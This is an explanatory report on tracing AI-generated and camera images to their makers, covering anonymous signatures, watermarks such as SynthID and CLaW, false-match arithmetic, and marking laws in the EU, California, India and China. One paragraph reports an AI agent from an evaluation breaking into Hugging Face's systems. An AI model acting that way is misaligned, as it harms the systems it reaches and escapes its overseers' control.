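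Ryan built a prototype from a camera sensor and a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, and used it to demonstrate the steps from taking a picture to verifying it. The main performance figures are projections from published benchmarks, not measurements of the prototype. They include a delay of less than 100 milliseconds in the camera and less than half a second to verify a picture at a million new pictures a day. Ryan calculated that the register would grow by 56 gigabytes a year, based on 153 bytes per record.

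### The case for having no route back

If Paquin's news agency can identify its photographer, it has to resist every court order, hacker and bribed employee, and trust its own future management, for as long as the records exist. With a BBS credential, the agency can truthfully say that the signature shows only that one of its members took the picture. Unlike Google's promise not to keep records, this protection doesn't depend on a company policy that could change.

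The argument covers only what the agency learns from the signature. An editor who sent someone to the town, paid for the pictures or received them by e-mail may know the photographer's name anyway. Untraceable signatures would therefore help most in a large, loose network whose members can submit pictures anonymously.

Other parts of the record can also identify people. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* describes a fictional human rights organisation that removes its name from footage of a war zone. In an extract in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, a state notices that the footage carries the same software signature as videos the organisation has published elsewhere. Few people in the region use that software, so the match identifies the organisation. Hiding the certificate would not have protected the organisation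 if the record still named the software.

### The case against

Untraceable signatures also harm honest members when another member misuses them. Suppose one of the agency's 800 photographers signs an AI-generated picture of a massacre. The agency can't find out from the signature who did it or which other pictures that person signed. It could replace all 800 credentials, but unless it identified the culprit some other way, it would give that person a new one too. Readers would have reason to doubt every anonymous picture from the agency, including the genuine evidence that the system was supposed to protect.

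Fraud investigators would also no longer be able to link claims made by the same fraud ring. Some designers of BBS systems accept that full unlinkability does not suit every use. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) adds optional pseudonyms for verifiers that need to recognise returning holders, which work much like basenames in security chips.

*VeilFL* goes further and identifies a member after a set number of linked faults. It is designed for federated learning, in which many devices train an AI model together. In that setting, a computer can check whether a contribution breaks a numerical limit. No comparable test would show that a driver has lied about a car door, so people would have to decide which pictures counted as faults.

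An insurer can refuse anonymous pictures or ask for the original, because the claimant wants money and has to cooperate. Readers of an anonymous picture online have no such leverage over whoever posted it, so they can only judge the group that vouches for it. A news agency can vet 800 photographers before giving them credentials, and it puts its reputation behind their work. A phone maker sells to anyone, so untraceable signatures are easier to justify for the agency than for ten million phones.

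## How AI image services trace a picture to an account

A phone maker that issued BBS credentials could not tell which customer had signed a picture. An AI image service has more information about its customers, because they usually log in before they make anything. If the driver had uploaded the photo of the dented door to such a service instead of editing it on the phone, the signature on the result would identify only the company. To find the driver, investigators would need the company's records, or a hidden mark in the picture that identifies the account.

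### What the companies put in a picture

OpenAI marks images from ChatGPT, from its coding tool Codex and from its API, which other companies' apps use to access its models. Supported images get a C2PA record and SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed. The watermark is a set of tiny changes to the picture itself, so it can survive when a website strips out the record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company uses both because the record holds more information and the watermark is more durable.

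Anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's checking page. If the page finds either mark, the picture came from OpenAI's tools, but the result doesn't identify who made it. If the page finds neither, OpenAI draws no conclusion, because the picture may predate the marks or have lost them.

Google puts its SynthID watermark on all its AI-generated imagery. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, report more than ten billion watermarked images and video frames. A month later, Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, announced that people could check images for the watermark in Google's Gemini app. According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the app recognises only the output of Google's own tools, although other companies have adopted SynthID too. An insurer would therefore have to try other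 companies' checkers as well. Google also tells users that a missing watermark means its AI did not make the picture, which is too strong because Google says on the same page that many alterations can make the watermark undetectable.

SynthID can also hold a payload, a hidden number that a detector reads. Engineers build such a system by training two neural networks together. The first hides a number in a picture. The training program then alters the picture at random, for example by compressing it, and the second network tries to recover the number. Training rewards correct recovery but limits how far the marked picture may differ from the original. A longer number is harder to hide, so designers must trade length against invisibility and durability.

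Gowal and colleagues explain that the payload lets SynthID serve different models, users and deployment scenarios. "Users" could mean the companies that license the watermark or the people who type the prompts. Only a separate number for each person would make it possible to trace the picture of the crushed door to the driver.

Young and colleagues at Microsoft recommend that AI providers consider a similar combination of marks, signing their images and adding a watermark that can lead back to the signed record. Where the risk of abuse is high, they suggest that providers also compute fingerprints from their images and store them. These are recommendations to the industry, so they are weak evidence of what Microsoft keeps about its own customers.

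### Searching for a stored copy

Young and colleagues discuss a kind of fingerprint called a soft hash. Unlike an ordinary hash, it changes only a little when the picture changes a little. For example, a service could divide each picture into eight areas and write 1 for an area brighter than average and 0 for a darker one. The picture of the crushed door might give 10110010, then 10110110 after an e-mail program compresses it, which still matches in seven of the eight places. The service can find the closest stored fingerprint and look up which account made the matching picture. This works even if the traced copy has lost its signature and watermark.

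OpenAI has described tools of this general kind. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says that the company's internal reverse-image and audio search can trace videos to Sora, its video generator, "with high accuracy", and that it built these tools on earlier systems for ChatGPT's images. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) mentions internal tools that help assess whether OpenAI's products made a given image. Neither description mentions accounts. But OpenAI keeps chats in the accounts that made them, so a match with a picture in a saved chat would probably lead to the account.

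Many Sora videos carried a moving, visible watermark with the creator's name, so tracing them to an account required no search. Any viewer could have linked two videos by the same person. OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026.

The company's signature can still speed up a search, because a C2PA record can include the time of creation. A service that made 100 million images a day would make about 1,157 per second on average. It could compare the disputed picture with the images made in the recorded second instead of the whole day's output.

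### What police and insurers can demand

According to its European privacy policy, OpenAI collects customers' names, contact details, dates of birth and payment information, as well as their prompts and the images they upload. Under the company's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), American police can get account details with a subpoena, but they need a warrant or its equivalent for content, which would include the driver's prompts.

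Under OpenAI's policy, a request must contain enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Police who have only the picture of the crushed door can't meet this requirement, because they are still trying to find the account. The policy includes no procedure for submitting a picture and asking whose it is. OpenAI might agree to run its internal search first, but it doesn't promise to.

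An insurer would have to use a civil subpoena, which OpenAI (2026) handles under a separate procedure. In both civil and government cases, the company's general rule is to notify the user before disclosing data, unless the law forbids notice. The driver might therefore learn early that the insurer is suspicious.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 government requests for account details and disclosed data for 146 of them, covering 307 accounts. It also received 75 requests for content and disclosed data for 62, covering 84 accounts. In the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, requests for account details rose to 620 and requests for content to 146. These figures cover all of OpenAI's services and don't separate out requests about images.

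Even a valid request can arrive too late. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that the company keeps a chat until the customer deletes it, then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Suppose the driver makes the picture on 1 March and deletes the chat on 2 March. The chat may be gone by 1 April, before an insurer that takes six weeks to assess the claim requests it. A copy saved separately in the account's file library would survive, and OpenAI keeps some data longer for security or legal reasons. Police who act in time can ask the company to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90.

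### Investigations that start from an account

A provider can avoid having to trace a picture if it notices the misuse on its own service. In February 2026, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), OpenAI announced bans on accounts linked to romance scams, law enforcement in China and influence operations, one of which tried to smear the Japanese prime minister. Some of the account holders had used ChatGPT alongside social media accounts while posing as a dating agency, law firms or American officials. OpenAI's evidence was the accounts' activity on its own service, which it could examine without a provenance signature. The bans stopped the accounts but did not prove who was behind them.

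OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers to check past image requests for signs of biological misuse. According to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the company suspends accounts in some cases where the misuse continues. In the first half of 2026, it made 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation.

Tracing is harder for an outsider. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 attack in which an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack and began to reconstruct the agent's actions, but it had no standard way to tell from the traffic which company's model was responsible. OpenAI had separately noticed strange activity in one of its own evaluations. The companies traced the attack to that evaluation, not to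 a criminal, only after they connected the records from their two investigations.

Chocron and colleagues study agents, but the evidence is split in the same way when an insurer receives a fake picture. The insurer has the picture, the AI provider has the account, and neither can connect the two alone. The researchers think ordinary methods, such as platform records, payment trails and court orders, are enough for a single case. They worry about volume, because each case requires separate requests to several organisations. An insurer with 40 suspicious claims might have to go through the procedure 40 times.

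### Hiding a signed identifier in the picture

Some researchers want to put the customer's identifier into the picture, so that nobody has to search for a stored copy. Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*, published such a design in April. They call it steganographic attribution, after steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking files. It works like this:

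1. The image service signs the customer's identifier with its private key and hides the signature, or a short fingerprint of it, in each picture the customer makes.
2. After somebody posts a picture, a classifier examines it together with its caption.
3. If the classifier judges the combination harmful, the system extracts the hidden data and verifies them.
4. Investigators match the identifier to a person, using whatever other records they may lawfully obtain.

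The classifier reads captions because a caption can make a harmless picture threatening. In the researchers' example, somebody posts a generated picture of a foreign street with the words "I know your address".

Researchers tested five ways of hiding identifying data in 1,100 images. Three hide the entire 1,024-bit signature, which fails verification if a single bit changes. The other two spread a 32-bit fingerprint over the picture as faint noise and can tolerate some errors. After heavy JPEG compression, the three signature methods failed on every image, while the two noise methods still worked on 97% and 77% of images.

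The paper gives conflicting results for blurring. According to the text, the three exact methods never survive it, but in the results table one survives every time and the other two survive in more than 70% of images. The table's figures for blurring match those the text gives for unaltered images, so the researchers may have mislabelled that part of the table.

The tests also leave out much of what an investigator would need. Guan and colleagues used an existing collection of images in place of AI-generated ones. They checked whether a recovered fingerprint matched the one they had put in, which is easier than finding one customer among a million. They didn't test the last step, linking the identifier to a person.

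The classifier would worry me more than the watermark if it decided whose identity to extract.

It got almost 95% of its validation examples right. If it did equally well on a million posts, of which 1,000 were harmful, it would flag about 950 harmful posts and 50,000 harmless ones, so nearly everyone it exposed would have done nothing wrong. Even a correct flag can lead to the wrong person, because the hidden identifier belongs to whoever generated the street scene, and somebody else may have added the threat.

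### A 48-bit number for each customer

In October 2026 Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CLaW*, published a design that reads a customer's number without needing every bit intact. It works with diffusion models, image generators that start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps:

1. The service gives each customer a different 48-bit number and keeps a register of them.
2. A neural network turns the customer's number into a faint pattern.
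3. The generator adds the pattern during the last tenth of the steps.
4. A second network tries to read the number from the unfinished picture. If it isn't confident enough, the generator strengthens the pattern.
5. To trace a published picture, the second network reads 48 bits from it. The service finds the customer whose number agrees in the most places, and accepts the match only if enough places agree.

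The timing in step 3 is essential. Without it, the second network read only 56% of the bits correctly with one generator and 61% with another, where guessing would get 50%. Late in the process, the main content of the picture has already formed, and few steps remain that could erase the pattern.

Song and colleagues tested 1,000 pictures from each of two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, with simulated registers of up to a million customers. With a million customers, CLaW traced 99.8% of the unaltered Stable Diffusion pictures and all of the unaltered FLUX pictures. After common changes such as compression and cropping, it traced 96.5% and 98.0%, while RivaGAN, an older method, traced about 86% and 89%.

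In the hardest of their other tests, the network read an average of 84% of the bits correctly, or about 40 out of 48. The researchers required at least 44 for a match, so a service with that rule would usually report no match for such a picture, which is better than accusing the wrong customer.

### How often an innocent customer would match

The second network produces 48 bits even from a picture that contains no number. By chance, those bits could resemble an innocent customer's number.

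A 4-bit number makes the calculation easy to follow. Suppose a customer's number is 1011 and the service accepts a match in at least three places. Of the 16 possible readings, one agrees in all four places and four agree in exactly three. A random reading therefore matches with probability 5/16. In general, for a number of K bits and a threshold of m, the probability is

P = [C(K, m) + C(K, m + 1) + … + C(K, K)] / 2^K

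where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j places out of K.

With 64 bits and a threshold of 56, 5,130,659,561 of the about 1.84 × 10^19 possible readings match, so P is about 2.8 × 10^-10. Multiplying P by the number of customers gives the expected number of false matches for one picture.

| Length and threshold | Chance of matching one customer | Expected false matches among a million | Expected false matches among a billion |
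|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits, at least 56 | 2.8 × 10^-10 | 0.0003 | 0.28 |
| 48 bits, at least 45 | 6.6 × 10^-11 | 0.00007 | 0.07 |
| 48 bits, at least 44 | 7.6 × 10^-10 | 0.0008 | 0.76 |
| 32 bits, at least 25 | 0.001 | 1,051 | about 1 million |

The last row uses the 32-bit length of Guan and colleagues' fingerprint. One of their noise methods got up to about seven bits wrong after blurring. A service that tolerated that many errors could confirm a suspicion about one customer, but it could not usefully search its whole register.

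The 48-bit rows agree fairly well with experiment. Song and colleagues ran CLaW on 6,000 unmarked images with a register of a million. At a threshold of 44, it wrongly matched 0.05% of the images to somebody, compared with 0.08% in theory. At 45, it wrongly matched 0.01%, compared with 0.007% in theory. Raising the threshold from 44 to 45 also reduced correct traces from 98.5% to 97.3%.

The formula assumes that each bit the detector reads from an unmarked picture is like a coin toss. If pictures of plain white walls always produced nearly the same reading, the customer whose number was closest to that reading would repeatedly be falsely accused. A provider should therefore test its detector on many kinds of ordinary pictures before anyone relies on the formula in court.

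The expected number of false matches grows with the number of pictures checked as well as the number of customers. If an insurer submitted 10,000 unmarked pictures to a service with a million customers and the 64-bit rule, the service should expect about three false matches. It could avoid most of them by first checking whether a picture has a watermark, which SynthID does separately from reading the payload. If that check wrongly accepted one unmarked picture in 1,000, and its errors were independent of the matching errors, the expected number would fall to about 0.003.

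The same arithmetic helps explain why Young and colleagues doubt that fingerprints can give high-confidence results. A search for a stored copy compares the picture with every image the service has made. With ten billion stored images and the 64-bit rule, even random fingerprints would give about three false matches per search, and real pictures of cars resemble each other much more than random numbers do. Fingerprints are still useful in manual investigations, the role Young and colleagues give them, because an examiner can look at three candidates and discard the wrong ones.

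### Who can read the number

Anyone who can read a customer's hidden number can link that customer's pictures, even without the register that matches numbers to names. Deleting the register would therefore hide the names but not prevent linking. If only the provider has the detector, the provider's position resembles that of the opener in a group signature scheme. If the detector leaked, the public could link a customer's pictures as easily as it can link two photos from the same Nikon camera.

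The public checkers from OpenAI and Google reveal less, since they report where a picture came from but not who made it. Young and colleagues still warn that attackers can learn from a public detector's results, and recommend extra safeguards before a company makes one available. Google limits each user of the Gemini app to about ten image checks a day.

### From the account to the person

A family may share an account, a thief may use a stolen one, or the account may belong to a business. If the driver had used a photo-editing app built on OpenAI's API, OpenAI's records would probably lead to the app's developer, and investigators would then need the developer's records to find the driver.

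A hidden number is also weaker evidence than a stored chat. Gowal and colleagues list forgery among the threats to a watermark, and the signature in Guan and colleagues' design covers the customer's identifier but not the picture. A valid identifier therefore doesn't prove that the customer made the picture containing it. Before anyone accuses the customer, the provider should look for the picture in their account.

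If the chat still exists, it could be better evidence than any device signature. It might contain the original photo of the dent, the instruction to make the door look crushed, and the time of the request. Debevoise warned insurers that they must prove intentional deception, and an explicit instruction would help prove it. The insurer would still need evidence that the driver typed the instruction.

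### Models on a user's own computer

None of these methods works if the driver runs an image model on their own computer. Some developers let anyone download their models, including the two that Song and colleagues tested. No company then has an account or a log to search, and the program doesn't have to sign or watermark its output.

Images made with a downloadable model can sometimes be traced, because many people use such a model through a company that runs it for them. Chocron and colleagues point out that this company can link each request to an account, just as OpenAI can. They also argue that criminals who deploy agents often choose commercial services, which are convenient and offer the most capable models. That argument is weaker for images, since a fraudster doesn't need the best model to make a dent look worse.

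Guan and colleagues acknowledge that provider logs fail when people run open-source tools locally, but they don't estimate how much fraud or disinformation is made this way. A reliable estimate would be difficult because providers report only misuse of their own services, and a count of unmarked fakes could include pictures that lost their marks or came from a service that adds none.

Suppose an insurer confirms that 200 pictures in its files are AI fakes and finds a provider's mark in 80. Home computers could have produced anywhere from none to all of the other 120, or up to 60% of the total. The insurer has no provider to ask about those 120, so it would do better to request the original files and inspect the cars.

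## Laws on marking AI content and the fear of unmasking

An insurer that finds no mark in a fake picture doesn't know which company to ask about it. The EU, California, India and China now require AI services to add marks, and human rights groups worry that the marks will expose people who need to stay anonymous. None of the four sets of rules requires a picture to carry its maker's name. The rules differ more in which records a company must keep, and investigators usually need those records to find a person.

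### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. In the example of the crushed door, the duty falls on the company behind the AI editing tool, not on the driver, and an ordinary photograph would need no mark.

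The Act doesn't specify what the mark must contain. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, fills in the details for companies that choose to sign it. The European Commission's (2026) list, updated on 18 November, has 266 signatories, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Apple. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act.

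Signatories must normally put two marks in a picture: a signed record in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark. The record has to state whether AI generated or altered the content. The code encourages companies to add the time and the names of the AI system and its provider, but it doesn't require or encourage them to identify the device or the user. It advises against adding "privacy-sensitive" information unless this is strictly necessary or the user requests it. Companies that add such information must comply with data protection law, and the code recommends storing it apart from the AI mark. IPTC (2026) takes this as encouragement to use CAWG's separate statements, and considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata.

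An unlinkable signature could comply, because the mark doesn't have to distinguish one device or customer from another. A web service that signs every customer's pictures with the same company key already hides each customer's identity from the public. One-use certificates like the Pixel's should also qualify. A BBS credential would be harder to defend, since C2PA doesn't accept one for the main signature. The code allows other techniques, but a company that uses them has to prove to regulators that they work at least as well.

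Data protection law may even favour unlinkable signatures. WITNESS's *Privacy-First Transparency* (2026), a response to the code's first draft, warned that persistent identifiers could allow profiling and let people link someone's activity across different settings. A certificate that a camera reuses for every photograph is such an identifier.

The code is less clear about anonymous copies, such as those Paquin's second prototype makes. Signatories must try to preserve existing metadata marks when their AI tools process a file, and their terms of use must forbid customers from removing or tampering with those marks. Changes that keep the information accurate and functional are exempt. If a newspaper replaced the certificate on an AI-edited picture with a zero-knowledge proof, the AI label would survive but the issuer could no longer recognise the device. The code doesn't specify whether that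 would be tampering.

### Logs and detectors under the EU code

The code doesn't require companies to keep logs. They may store fingerprints or logs of their output to help recognise it later, but they must let users control what is stored and for how long, and must delete it once it has served its purpose. The code also rules out any general commitment to retain prompts. Someone who misuses AI-generated media could therefore use the same privacy controls as an honest user. Account records are separate from these logs, and OpenAI, for one, keeps them for its own reasons.

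The code gives police no new right to these records, so they have to use their ordinary powers. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has also let authorities in one member state order many online services in another to hand over data, normally within ten days.

The code gives police easy access to detectors. Each signatory must offer a free tool that checks for its own marks, and may not limit the number of checks by police, regulators, journalists, researchers or civil society groups. Insurers are not on that list, but they can still use the public tool and download a signed result containing a hash of the picture and the time of the check, which might help if the driver later disputed the finding. The signatory must delete the picture as soon as it has checked it, but may temporarily keep minimal traffic logs for security.

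One provision could undermine anonymity. If a watermark contains additional information, the company must include it in the detection result. A service might hide a 48-bit customer number in every picture, as in Song and colleagues' design. Under a literal reading of the provision, anyone could then check fifty pictures from a disinformation campaign and see that one account had made them all. A hostile government could link a dissident's cartoons the same way. Data protection law would probably stop a company from displaying such a number, but an explicit ban in the code would be safer.

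### California's rules for AI services and cameras

California's legislature passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in 2025 to cover devices that capture images. The British copyright research centre CREATe notes that the requirements for AI services took effect on the same day as the EU's. They apply to services with more than a million monthly users. Each picture must contain a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the name and version of the AI system, the time and date, and a unique identifier.

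The Act doesn't define the identifier further or require it to identify a user. If a service gives every picture its own number and records which account made it, the number could lead to that account. OpenAI asks police to identify the account unambiguously before it discloses data, and the number might be enough when the picture alone is not. But the Act doesn't require anyone to keep such a record, so a valid warrant or subpoena could still produce nothing.

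The Act is more exact than the EU code about personal data. Its definition of "personal provenance data" covers unique information about a device if someone could reasonably associate it with a particular user. The service's public detector must not reveal such data, but the Act doesn't ban it from the file itself, so an investigator with other software might still be able to read it.

The camera rules apply to devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028. Manufacturers must offer a hidden disclosure of the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The disclosure must be on by default, but the owner can turn it off. It doesn't have to include a serial number, so a group signature or a BBS credential could carry everything the Act requires. However, the Act ties the duty to widely adopted technical standards, which for now means C2PA and its ordinary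 certificates. Of the designs on sale, the Pixel's fits these rules best.

The amendment also makes the choice of signature more important. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms may not knowingly strip out standard provenance data if they can feasibly keep it. Social media sites have often removed the record and the certificate with it. Once they stop, anyone could link pictures from a camera with a single certificate, even if they were posted on different accounts. That would help link the fifty disinformation pictures, but it would also expose an activist who keeps one account under a real name and another under a false one.

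### India's rules and the records behind them

India's rules on "synthetically generated information" took effect on 20 February 2026 as an amendment to its rules for online services. They cover realistic pictures, audio and video that people could mistake for a real person or event. A service that offers tools for making such content must label it visibly or audibly. Where technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata or a similar mark that includes a unique identifier for the "computer resource" that made the content.

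The identifier therefore refers to the service's tool, not its user. The amendment does not require the mark to include personal data, but does not specifically prohibit it either.

The older parts of the rules are more useful to an investigator. Services must keep a user's registration details for 180 days after the account closes. If they remove unlawful content, they must also keep it and the associated records for 180 days, or longer if a court or an authorised agency asks. They must provide information within 72 hours of a written demand from an agency investigating an offence. The 2026 amendment also requires services to warn users that, subject to the law, misuse could lead to their identity being disclosed to a victim.

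An unlinkable signature could probably satisfy the marking rule if it came with the required identifier. It would do little to protect a user who registered under a real name, because the service would have to hand over the registration details regardless of what the signature concealed.

### China's labels and verified users

China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. An AI service must put a hidden label in each file's metadata. The label marks the content as synthetic and includes the service's name or code and a number for the content. Websites that distribute the file check for this label and add their own name or code and another number. The measures don't require a user's name in the label.

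China can leave the user's name out of the label because services already have it. Its rules on deep synthesis, in force since 2023, require services to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or an identity card. The content number can then link a picture to a verified person if the service has recorded which user received which number.

Under the measures, a service may give a user a picture without the visible AI label if the user asks for one and the service has explained the user's responsibilities. The service must then log who received the picture and keep the log for at least six months. This would apply to a driver who asked for an unlabelled picture of a crushed door. The Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to assist the police and state security agencies.

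A signature that hid the device could supplement a Chinese label but not replace it. It would conceal very little, because the service, its content number and its verified customer would all remain on record. China's identity system for AI agents, as He and colleagues describe it, follows a similar pattern, in which trading partners see a pseudonym and the state can find the person.

| | EU | California | India | China |
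|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the mark identify? | Only that AI was involved; the code encourages naming the service | The AI service, or a camera's maker and model | The service's tool | The service, with a number for the content |
| Is personal data in the mark required, allowed or barred? | Allowed if strictly necessary or at the user's request | Allowed, but the service's detector may not show it | Not required or specifically barred | Not required or specifically barred |
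| Must the company keep records? | The code requires none | The Act requires none | Registration details, for 180 days after the account closes | Logs, for at least six months |
| Who may demand them? | Authorities with ordinary legal powers | Courts, and police with the right warrant or subpoena | Courts and authorised agencies | Police and other authorities |
| Would an unlinkable signature comply? | Yes, if it meets the technical requirements | Probably, if it follows a widely adopted standard | Probably, with the tool's identifier | Only alongside the required label |

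The differences in record-keeping rules would decide many cases. Suppose the driver makes the picture on 1 March and closes the account the next day. In the EU or California, the marking rules would not stop the company from deleting its records at once. In India, it would have to keep the registration details until 29 August, and in China it would have to keep its logs until at least 1 September. An insurer that became suspicious after six weeks would still have time to seek the records in India and China, although it might need the police to request them.

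### WITNESS's scenarios

WITNESS, which has spent years helping people film human rights abuses, supports Content Credentials, but in July 2026 it published a study of how they could be used for surveillance. The study uses seven invented scenarios and groups the dangers into three types: misuse of regulation, capture of the system's architecture, and careless implementation. WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) reports that about thirty experts reviewed the work, and an accompanying research paper presents the technical analysis. Expert review can show that a scenario is technically possible, but not how often anything similar happens.

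Techdirt quotes a scenario in which a documentary filmmaker installs editing software that supports C2PA because her foreign distributors require it. The software asks for her name, e-mail address and country. By default, it uses CAWG's identity extension to attach her account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off in an advanced settings panel, but she has never opened it. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers who are trying to organise, and when she sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, the file includes her name.

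None of the anonymous signature schemes would have protected her, because the software had written her name into the record. The EU code wouldn't have either, because it covers AI-generated and AI-altered content and she had used no AI. Techdirt blames mandates to mark AI content, but in this scenario commercial partners demanded the software. Mandates could still contribute indirectly by making the technology so common that distributors expect it.

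Much of the technology in the scenario already exists. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Verified Video*, an Adobe product manager demonstrates that the editing program Premiere can add a user's identity to a file and include the credentials of all the source files in the finished video. The demonstration describes identity as something users add themselves, whereas the filmmaker's software adds it without asking. The scenario therefore depends on a bad default setting, which a software maker could quickly introduce or remove.

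Users can also be identified without making a mistake. In one scenario, a government passes a law against disinformation and uses the identity attached to a reporter's tools to find her. WITNESS points out that a government could require journalists to register before their work may carry verified credentials, without any change to C2PA's specification. A verifier couldn't distinguish this forced registration from a legitimate use of identity, such as a news agency naming its staff.

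People who only view pictures could also be harmed. A writer from the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk, who attended the launch, mentions a scenario in which someone is refused a job for having verified content that the government disliked. The refusal is fictional, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that some checking tools contact a server, so a record of the verification is possible.

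WITNESS also considers what an observer could learn by combining many files. A state could collect the public records of an activist's photographs and use the times, places and device details to map the activist's movements over months. Unlinkable signatures would make this harder, but not if the activist posted everything from one account or left precise locations in the records.

### What WITNESS wants changed

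The study proposes red lines and new forms of oversight, which WITNESS wants in place before anyone is harmed. Its lead author, Jacobo Castellanos, argued at the launch that governance may be the most powerful remedy but gets the least attention. According to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, he wants governments, companies, journalists and standards bodies to develop the safeguards together while the technology is still taking shape.

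The organisation made more specific demands while the EU was drafting its code. It had complained that the first draft didn't mention privacy at all. In WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026), it found privacy protections for watermarks and fingerprints but none for signed metadata, which most companies would use. It proposed to:

- keep personal information out of signed metadata by default, unless it is strictly necessary or the user chooses to include it
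- let companies remove personal information from a record if the person concerned asks or the record doesn't need it
- make information about tools and edits compulsory, while protecting anything that leads back to a person
- keep a requirement to build marks into AI models that people can download.

The final code partly meets the first demand through its advice on privacy-sensitive information. It contains no explicit exception for removing a person's details, and information about tools and edits remains optional. It encourages developers of downloadable models to build in a watermark. WITNESS had argued that if the code left a gap there, nothing would hinder disinformation campaigns that run their own models.

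The distinction between tools and people is sensible, but when few people use a tool, naming it can identify them, as in WITNESS's scenario of the human rights group identified by its software. Naming a program that 4,000 people in a war zone use reveals little, but if only six use it, naming it comes close to naming the user. A rule that made such information compulsory would need an exception for cases where the group of possible users is small, which WITNESS's proposed text for the second draft does not spell out.

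### The World Privacy Forum on identity

Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon reached related conclusions for the World Privacy Forum in September 2025, using technical documents and interviews instead of scenarios. They trace how identity was removed from the core C2PA standard and then taken up by another body, CAWG. Version 2.0 of the standard, from January 2024, removed references to identifiable people and organisations, which its drafters called "a significant departure from previous versions". CAWG first met a month later, partly to provide a place for work on identity, and approved its own identity specification that September.

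C2PA's core standard doesn't identify people, but a program that combines it with CAWG's extension writes a name into the same file, and a user is unlikely to notice the difference. The World Privacy Forum found that actual products may override C2PA's privacy guidance, and that creators disagree about the purpose of the system. Some want their names permanently attached to protect their rights, while others don't want to be identified.

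A record can identify someone without including their name. The World Privacy Forum describes design software that can add the address of a user's cryptocurrency wallet to the record. The address stays the same from picture to picture, and anyone can look up its payments on a public blockchain. An artist who included it would lose the benefit of one-use certificates, because the address would link the pictures even though each had a new key.

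Removing information from a record may not keep it private either. C2PA's study of possible harms, which the World Privacy Forum quotes, explains that a watermark or fingerprint can lead back to an earlier version of the record that still contains the sensitive details. Suppose a photographer publishes a picture with its location, then publishes a copy without it. If a service has stored the first record, a reader could use the copy's watermark to find the location. The EU code requires both signed metadata and watermarks for AI content, so companies that use the watermark to find stored records will need a way to delete old versions.

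### People who want sources to be identifiable

The strongest official support for identifying sources comes from legislators in India. Since 2021, its rules have required large messaging services to be able to identify the first person in India to send a message, if a court or an authorised official orders it for a serious offence. WhatsApp challenged that rule in court, arguing that it would break encryption. In September 2025, a parliamentary committee went further and suggested exploring licences for people who create AI content. The provision on telling victims who harmed them has a more sympathetic purpose, because a woman whose face appears in a pornographic fake needs to know whom to sue.

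European police chiefs made a similar argument about encryption in a joint declaration in April 2024. They said technology companies must remain able to give investigators data about suspected criminals under a lawful order, and rejected the idea that the public has to choose between privacy and safety. The declaration concerns messages, not device signatures, but the same reasoning would count against a phone maker that issued untraceable BBS credentials to ten million customers.

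Government security agencies have been more interested in spreading Content Credentials than in identifying their users. In guidance from January 2025, the US National Security Agency and its partners recommended wide and secure adoption to protect trust in media. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-funded group that promotes the standard, does argue for verifiable identity. Its *Proving Identity in Provenance* describes audiences who can't tell whether a post really came from its supposed author, and calls verifiable identity essential for restoring trust online. The group wants creators to be able to prove who they are, which would help a charity that fraudsters have impersonated but wouldn't force the fraudsters to identify themselves.

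Insurers have a different complaint. Insurance Thought Leadership's *A Hidden Issue in New AI Laws* describes an insurer that has to decide on a claim after a system has stripped the provenance data from a picture. The insurer is "still guessing" even though the law was obeyed. Preserving those records better would solve much of the problem without identifying anyone. To find a fraud ring, an insurer would also need a way to link pictures to one another, which the marking rules in the EU and California don't guarantee.

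Neither side has measured how much tracing would achieve. Nobody appears to have published a count of frauds that investigators solved, or failed to solve, because of a device signature.

### C2PA's position and the lack of recorded cases

C2PA doesn't appear to have published a reply to WITNESS or the World Privacy Forum. It may see little need to argue with WITNESS, a member. Castellanos co-chairs C2PA's task force on threats and harms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jacobo Castellanos*, and C2PA says it based its assessment of harms partly on WITNESS's work. The study is a warning from people who help shape the standard, so it is harder to dismiss as hostility to the technology.

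In its white paper, C2PA describes adoption as opt-in and says that its specifications take account of privacy and human rights. This protects against careless defaults only if software makers follow the guidance, and it doesn't stop a government from making identity disclosure compulsory. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* also lists the risk that marketplaces for journalism and creative work will disadvantage people who can't consistently use the tools, including those who avoid them for privacy reasons.

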